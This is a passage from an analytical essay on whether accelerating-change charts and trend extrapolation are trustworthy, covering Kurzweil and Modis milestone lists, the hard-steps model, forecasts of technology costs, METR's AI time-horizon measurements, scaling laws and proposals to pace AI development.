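Kelly adds that any exponential curve on an ordinary scale looks almost vertical at its latest point, because the chart has to fit the latest value. This is true, but it is separate from the problem of selection. A plot of transistor counts will always show a misleading "knee" near the end, even though the growth in transistors is real, whereas the growth in a plot of milestones may itself come from how the milestones were chosen.

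Kurzweil replied to both men, in an email to Drum and in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), that nobody can validly extend a line on a logarithmic time axis. He is right, since such an axis runs from ten years ago to one year ago to a month ago and never reaches the future. He added that the charts are meant to show only that acceleration has happened. This answers Drum's point about weekly inventions, but not the problem of how events are selected, which affects the past as much as the future.

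For forecasts, Kurzweil prefers a chart with an ordinary time axis that shows how long inventions took to reach a quarter of the American population. In a talk from the same year, Kurzweil (2006) gives half a century for the telephone and seven years for the Web. These figures are better evidence because adoption by a quarter of the population has a definite date. But the comparison still depends on which inventions he picks. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every house, while the Web could use the wires and computers many households already had.

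### Fifteen lists

The agreement among the fifteen lists is less impressive because they are not separate measurements of the pace of history. Two of the lists are Modis's own, and he says that the other twelve sources influenced the one he published in 2002. He also supplied the precise dates for several of the others, including Sagan's and the one that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him. Of the twelve, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and Modis considered its dates there unreliable. He added his own list partly to fill that gap. The most recent part of the canonical chart, which matters most for any claim about the present, therefore rests largely on Modis's choices.

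Several of the lists have long stretches without acceleration. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. From 620 million to 41 million years ago, his events come roughly once per calendar day. Over the last 5,000 years they come roughly once per calendar second, with entries 4,800, 4,300, 3,800, 3,400 and 2,900 years ago. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling in the calendar instead of following the spacing of events. A list from a 1991 symposium in Los Angeles has one event every 100 million years between 600 million and 100 million years ago. In a list of early human species, the gaps average about 300,000 years in the older half and 370,000 in the younger half, so if anything they get longer.

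Putting milestone lists from different fields on one chart makes change appear to accelerate. Astronomers describe the early universe in steps of hundreds of millions of years, while researchers who study human origins use steps of hundreds of thousands. Even if the milestones in each list were evenly spaced, the intervals on the combined chart would get shorter toward the present.

Modis then sorted the 302 dates into time intervals that grow logarithmically toward the past, chosen so that each would contain one cluster of events. He says the choice was not arbitrary, because he had already seen the clusters on graphs with ordinary scales. But putting one milestone in each logarithmic interval comes close to imposing the rule that produces a straight line. The canonical list he published in 2003 has 27 dated milestones, or about 2.8 for every tenfold span of time.

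### Panov's list and Korotayev's formulas

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov provides a better case for independence. He listed twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution, without knowing of Modis's work. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that the two men had no sources in common. Most of Panov's were Russian works, and all of Modis's were in English. The lists are also quite different. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few match.

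Following Panov, Korotayev replaced each gap with its inverse, y, the number of milestones per year. He then looked for the curve that fitted best, where t is the calendar year:

- Modis's list: y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989
- Panov's list: y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. Both curves are almost exactly hyperbolic, and their singularities are only two years apart. They also resemble von Foerster's population curve, which has an exponent of 0.99 and a singularity in late 2026. Korotayev had seriously doubted such lists and still had many complaints about how their events were chosen and dated, but the agreement persuaded him that a simple regularity has governed evolution on Earth for four billion years.

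The result does count against Kurzweil's description of the pattern as exponential. But a fixed number of events per tenfold span produces the same kind of formula. With two events per span, each gap is 0.68a and the rate is about 1.46/a. This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1 and a singularity at the moment of writing. Korotayev's own formula for the total number of milestones, n, makes the connection plain:

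n = A − C·ln(T − t)

where A and C are constants and T is the date of the singularity. Each time the years remaining until T fall by a factor of ten, n rises by the same amount.

An R² of 0.999 is also easier to get than it sounds. The ages run from 10 billion years to a few decades, and the gap after an event cannot be longer than the event's age. Scattering 27 dates at random on a logarithmic scale over this range would typically give an R² of about 0.97. Modis's list is more regular than that, as one would expect from a method that puts one cluster in each interval.

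The fit also does little to narrow down the date. With an exponent of exactly 1, Modis's list gives an R² of 0.9989 for a singularity in 2029, 0.9986 for one in 2000 and 0.998 for one in 2100. Moving the singularity by a century barely affects the fit for a milestone two million years old, so the last few events on the list determine the date. Panov himself had calculated 2004, using a different method and one additional event, the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

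The regularity of Panov's list is harder to explain, because he did not use Modis's intervals. But much of the list follows the standard divisions of the past, such as the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, the periods of stone tools, and the Middle Ages. Russian and Western scholars largely share these divisions, which are finer for the recent past because more of its rocks, tools and documents survive. Two people who rely on them can therefore have the same bias without having read the same books. A stronger test would have people select events by a rule fixed in advance, without knowing how the dates would be used.

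Even people who accept the lists disagree about the future. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that Modis's series can be read either as the first half of a logistic curve or as the approach to a singularity. Modis preferred the logistic curve. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that an exponential trend would have brought "cosmic" milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. But this test, like the chart, depends on who chooses the milestones, and someone else might have counted the smartphone or gene editing.

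Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses a shorter list of fourteen milestones, from the control of fire to artificial intelligence (which he dates to 2023). He expects the next cluster around 2050 and a slowdown after that. The fit has an R² of 0.980, but about three-quarters of the variation comes from the three gaps since 1903, so the R² mostly reflects how well the curve fits a few recent points. Modis concedes that treating the milestones as equally important is a simplification.

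### Measuring output instead

The best reply on behalf of acceleration is that some evidence needs no milestones. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, distinguishes lists such as Sagan's from measured quantities such as economic output and computations per dollar. Korotayev reports that world output followed a particularly steep hyperbola until about 1973:

G = C/(T − t)²

where G is output and C a constant. The square is what one would expect if population and output per head both grew hyperbolically. Nobody can produce this acceleration by leaving out the Bronze Age. The early figures are rough, because economists estimate ancient output largely from population and an assumed income per head, but output certainly grew much faster in the twentieth century than in the tenth.

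Human economies have therefore really accelerated over the last few thousand years. But economic output can't show whether biological evolution accelerated too, and according to Korotayev, the economic acceleration gave way to a slowdown in the 1970s.

Eden also describes how the physicist Eric Chaisson compares galaxies, organisms and aeroplanes by their energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. The measure is a physical quantity, but someone still has to choose which galaxy, animal and aeroplane to plot. Chaisson accepts the acceleration and expects machines to surpass human intelligence, but sees no reason to treat that step as more important than earlier ones.

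### Histories that end with an observer

Even a perfect list of events would be biased, because the people who compile it are products of the history it describes. Kurzweil's chart passes through the class of mammals, the primates, the superfamily of apes, the family of hominids, the genus *Homo* and finally *Homo sapiens*, his own species. Each of these groups is nested within the previous one, and is smaller and younger. A chart centered on honeybees could pass in the same way through the arthropods, insects and bees to the honeybee.

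Observer selection is the bias that arises because only histories that produced observers can be observed. Suppose two universes each have a million planets with simple life. In one, evolution tends toward intelligence, and half the planets produce observers. In the other, it doesn't, and a single planet produces them by luck. Observers in both universes look back on an unbroken series of successes, because a failure at any step would have left nobody to look. They therefore can't use the series to tell which universe they live in. Some philosophers argue that our existence is itself evidence for the universe with more observers, but that argument does not depend on the milestones.

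The lucky planet's history is also not evidence of a purpose, even if it seems to lead toward its inhabitants. Better evidence of a tendency would come from other planets, or from steps that were not necessary for observers to exist, such as intelligence evolving in several separate lineages.

### Carter and the hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that evolution took a large part of the Sun's lifetime to produce humans. The similar timescales are odd because evolution depends on mutations and ecology, while the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear fusion. Carter considered three possibilities. If evolution typically needs about as long as a star like the Sun lasts, the match is a coincidence. If it typically needs much less time, observers should usually appear early in their star's life, and we did not. If it typically needs much more time, most planets never produce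 observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late in their star's life. Carter thought the third possibility most likely and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

The hard-steps model turns this into mathematics. Suppose that intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order, and that each step is so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than the planet stays habitable. If λᵢ is the chance per year of step i, the probability that all the steps have happened by time t is roughly

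P(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ·tⁿ/n!

Now consider only the planets that succeed within the habitable period T. The probability that such a planet has finished by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

The λs cancel, so it no longer matters how hard the steps were. On average, the last step happens at nT/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) of habitable time. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun may make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion. If T is 5.5 billion years and one billion remain, n is four or five. Common candidates for these steps include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, and human intelligence.

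The model also predicts that the hard steps on successful planets are evenly spaced on average, even if one is a thousand times harder than another. Each takes an average of T/(n + 1), which is about a billion years using the figures for the Earth. Carter's argument therefore does not support a law of accelerating evolution, because it suggests that the most important steps should not accelerate.

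Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright question whether hard steps exist in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). The main evidence that a step was hard is that it seems to have happened only once. But similar innovations may have evolved several times in lineages that died out without leaving a trace. The first lineage to succeed may also have occupied the available niche and kept later ones from developing.

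Mills and colleagues explain the timing by changes in the Earth's environment. Large, active animals need plenty of oxygen, for example, and for most of the planet's history the air contained too little. On this view, humans evolved when conditions allowed, neither early nor late. Geological processes determined the timing, so their explanation doesn't require a series of extremely improbable events.

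This is a plausible alternative, but it does not remove observer selection. On a planet where oxygen took twice as long to build up, the star might have ended life before observers evolved. The Earth's timing could therefore be typical or very lucky, and we would see the same thing in either case. Signs that complex cells also arose in another lineage, now extinct, would support Mills and colleagues, as would finding that oxygen-rich air is common on planets with life.

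## How well extrapolated trends have predicted, including in AI

People choose milestones after the event, so even a smooth curve through them is weak evidence about the future. A better test of extrapolation, which forecasters call hindcasting, is to extend a curve from a past date using only the data that existed then, and compare it with what happened next. This measures how wrong a forecast is likely to be, though it can't show that a trend is a law.

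### Forecasts of cost

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time, was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. Lafond and colleagues later found that Moore's and Wright's laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is little evidence that a forecast is right.

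Errors grow as trends are extrapolated further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why. They treated cost as a random walk with drift:

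y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. The forecaster takes the latest cost and continues the average change of the last m years. If K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

E[(error/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the slope, which produces an error that doubles when the forecast distance doubles. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the size of the shocks from the same few years of data. With five years of data, the typical error is about 1.5K one year ahead, 7.7K ten years ahead and 14K twenty years ahead. With 33 years of data, the typical error ten years ahead falls to 3.7K.

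When a forecast extends further ahead than the record reaches back (τ > m), uncertainty about the slope contributes more to the error than later shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to twenty years. The squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, because unusually fast or slow progress in one year tends to continue into the next. After they allowed for this, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as predicted. Beyond eleven years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

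Their choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became much more expensive. A forecaster partway through those records would not have known which ones to drop. The results therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, which a forecaster would also have to identify in advance.

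Solar panel prices have since tested the model. In 2013 a module cost 82 cents per watt. If the price had kept falling by about 10 per cent a year, it would have reached 27 cents in 2024, in 2013 money. By then, buyers outside the United States were paying the equivalent of roughly 8 cents, about a third of the forecast. That price is still within the model's 95 per cent range, which runs from about 6 cents to $1.30. A range that wide is not much help to someone building a factory, but a narrower one would have overstated the forecast's precision.

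Experts have often predicted less accurately than extrapolated trends. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT Technology Review's forecasts of breakthrough technologies were poor, and suggests following rates of improvement instead. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert and statistical forecasts with the actual 2019 costs of several energy technologies. The statistical forecasts were closer, though nearly all forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress.

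### Scoring Kurzweil and Modis

Most of Kurzweil's dated predictions are harder to score than predictions about prices. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he judged 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a year or two. He called 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a success rate of 86 per cent.

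In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to rate the predictions for 2009, and they found roughly half true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise for 2019 with new volunteers, they judged more than half of the predictions plainly false. Given the hindcasts, we would expect a lower score at twenty years than at ten.

Much of the gap between 86 per cent and about half comes from how the predictions were scored. Kurzweil gave credit for near misses on the date. He also divided the chapter into 147 predictions, while Armstrong divided it into 172, and a paragraph split into five easy predictions counts for more than one containing a single hard prediction. Neither method adjusts for difficulty, so predicting that computers would get smaller would earn as much credit as predicting self-driving cars.

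Even a numerical prediction can be disputed if its terms weren't defined in advance. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 million billion calculations a second by about 2009. In 2009, the fastest machine on the official list reached less than a tenth of that speed. After Daniel Lyons of Newsweek counted this prediction as wrong, Kurzweil replied that he regarded Google as one giant supercomputer.

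Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 failed only because they were too early. For example, he expected people to be forming relationships with automated companions and teachers by then, which became common a few years later. This is good evidence that he saw where the technology was heading, but the error in timing makes it poor evidence for a law that can be used to predict dates.

Modis, by contrast, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Smartphones let people go online without buying a computer, which is the kind of new method Kurzweil counts on. Predicting a ceiling requires a reason, just as predicting continued growth does, and a temporary slowdown in the data is not enough.

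### When the test runs out

The first difficulty in extrapolating AI trends is finding something to measure. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its most difficult part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

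A percentage cannot pass 100, so the score had to flatten whatever happened to ability. Suppose that ability raises the log-odds of solving a problem, ln(p/(1 − p)), and that the two versions of the test are equally hard. The log-odds rose from −2.9 to 3.7. The first half of that rise took the score from 5 to about 59 per cent, and the second half took it to 97.6. Another rise equal to either half would add only about 2 points. An analyst who plotted only the scores would see an S-curve and might wrongly conclude that AI's mathematical ability had levelled off.

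### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale without a fixed top. It measures how difficult a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on a collection of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and fitted a curve for each system:

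ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, so t = 2^(α/β). If β is 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50 per cent horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the system usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length, so it isn't 50% on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

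Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates give shorter doubling times, but they depend on where the fit begins. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's figures of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023. The estimates also depend on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

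These differences soon become large. In 400 days, a five-hour horizon grows to about 20 hours if it doubles every 196 days, just over 40 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and more than 110 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes making almost exactly this choice. In January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. By March her guess had risen to more than 100 hours. In November, METR published results on a new set that included much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The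 horizon had thus passed Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year within ten months.

METR had stopped trusting its older tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few tasks were that long. The scale has no upper limit, but extending it requires someone to write and time longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

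### What a doubling means

Several critics accept that AI ability has grown exponentially but question measuring it in human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them to human time, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. But they see no guarantee that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate among longer tasks.

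The data are also thin in places. *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best systems stood in 2025, and that developers could train for them because their topics were public. According to a reply to the post, the trend also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. Measurements of how long people take to do the tasks are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated that this might overstate the best systems' 50 per cent horizons by around 30 per cent, and could not rule out 60. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a 30 per cent overstatement shifts the date of reaching a given horizon by only about two months, and a 60 per cent overstatement shifts it by about six.

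A more serious limitation is that the tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. METR itself found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derives these estimates from scores on Epoch's index of general capability, and acknowledges objections that the index may be a poor guide and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

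A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if progress on real work followed the same line with a delay, it would be less than two years behind at 131 days per doubling. Naam finds the gap widening, however, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the METR-based line. The internal horizon still grew, and OpenAI (2026) reports in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

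In its November update, METR also tested AI systems on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The systems also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One reason is that developers train them by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when nobody knows for months whether a research direction was good. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) adds that software is unusually easy to practise on, since developers can copy a test environment thousands of times and reset it after each attempt. A robot can't reset its physical surroundings this way after a mistake such as dropping a glass.

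### Scaling laws

AI developers also rely on scaling laws, which relate performance to the size of a training run. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

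L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The constant E is a floor that more parameters and text cannot lower.

This is a conditional law, like Dennard's rule for transistors. If developers make the training run larger but keep the same kind of model, text and training method, the loss falls by a predictable amount. The formula contains no dates, and the predicted drop happens only if someone pays for the larger run.

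Estimates of the scaling law's constants have also changed. Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use about 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's implied increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and his colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model, which beat an older 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same computing power but far less text.

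In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's formula to data they recovered from a chart, and raised its floor, the lowest loss it allows at any size, from 1.69 to 1.82. Both versions fit the existing models well, but their predictions differ more at scales where nobody has data. For Hoffmann's 70-billion-parameter model, the original gives a loss of 1.94 and the revision 1.97. If a developer then multiplies both parameters and text by ten, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, the original predicts 1.81 and the revision 1.89. The original's prediction is below the revised floor.

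The formula also does not predict which new abilities, if any, will come with a lower loss. It does not cover the training after this initial stage that rewards models for correct answers, which has produced much recent progress.

### Choosing the pace

A trend in AI can continue only while developers have enough money, and enough chips and electricity to buy with it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $80 billion in five years and more than $1 trillion in eight. The chips come from a handful of factories, and the electricity may require new power stations and grid connections. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in METR's horizon and greater computing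 power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would double every 285 days instead of every 131. But researchers also use computing power to find better algorithms, so the slowdown could be greater.

Research labour, whether human or AI, also matters, as do researchers' expectations. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading laboratory assumes in planning that the horizon will double every four months. The chip industry's roadmaps were similarly based on expected progress.

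Political permission is the condition that most clearly depends on people's choices. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves.

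As a rough illustration, suppose such a rule added 90 days to every doubling of the horizon. The doubling time would go from 131 days to 221, so growth would still be exponential but somewhat slower than the average for 2019 to 2025. Whether governments could enforce the rule, especially in rival countries, is a hard political question. The proposals would make no sense if the pace were a law of nature.

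### Trend lines and mechanisms

Fisher and Severini think disputes about AI's future are less about the technology than about how people picture history. There is some truth in this, but the two sides also disagree about what makes a forecast reasonable, and recent results are relevant to that question.

People who trust trend lines can point out that reasoning from mechanisms often produces wrong forecasts. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that heavier use of reward-based training could have brought the horizon to eight hours by then, but it was a little over two. Progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without the expected jump. Cotra's January forecast, which relied on the long-run trend, later turned out too low, but extending the trend since 2023 would have predicted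 well in both years.

Those who demand a mechanism reply that a trend line doesn't show when the trend will end. World population was still above von Foerster's curve when its growth had already begun to fall below the rate the curve implied. Forecasters who know the causes of a trend can at least watch those causes for signs of change.

A METR report from November 2026 on AI research at Anthropic combines the two approaches. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing research probably account for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if this acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence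 (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. A single doubling of speed would only make the exponential steeper. The acceleration compounds only if each gain speeds up the next, and a trend line alone can't show that this will happen.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore divides the feedback into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first step is now much stronger. The second is less certain, because researchers test their ideas on computers, and extra labour achieves little without enough computing power. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without reaching that limit. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would slow progress immediately, but it could still do so later.

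Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates a similar limit, in which intelligence helps an agent choose which idea to test but does not shorten the test. An agent that picks the best idea 90 per cent of the time is at most nine times as fast as one that picks it 10 per cent of the time. Even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time with slow tests, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 with tests a hundred times faster, as in software. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker for purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, though a large training run can still take months.

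For forecasts of the next year or so, extending the trend line with wide error margins is hard to improve on. Longer forecasts depend more on what drives the trend. For Davidson, the key question is whether AI progress would keep speeding up with a fixed supply of chips. Nobody has been able to observe this, because the leading companies keep buying more chips.
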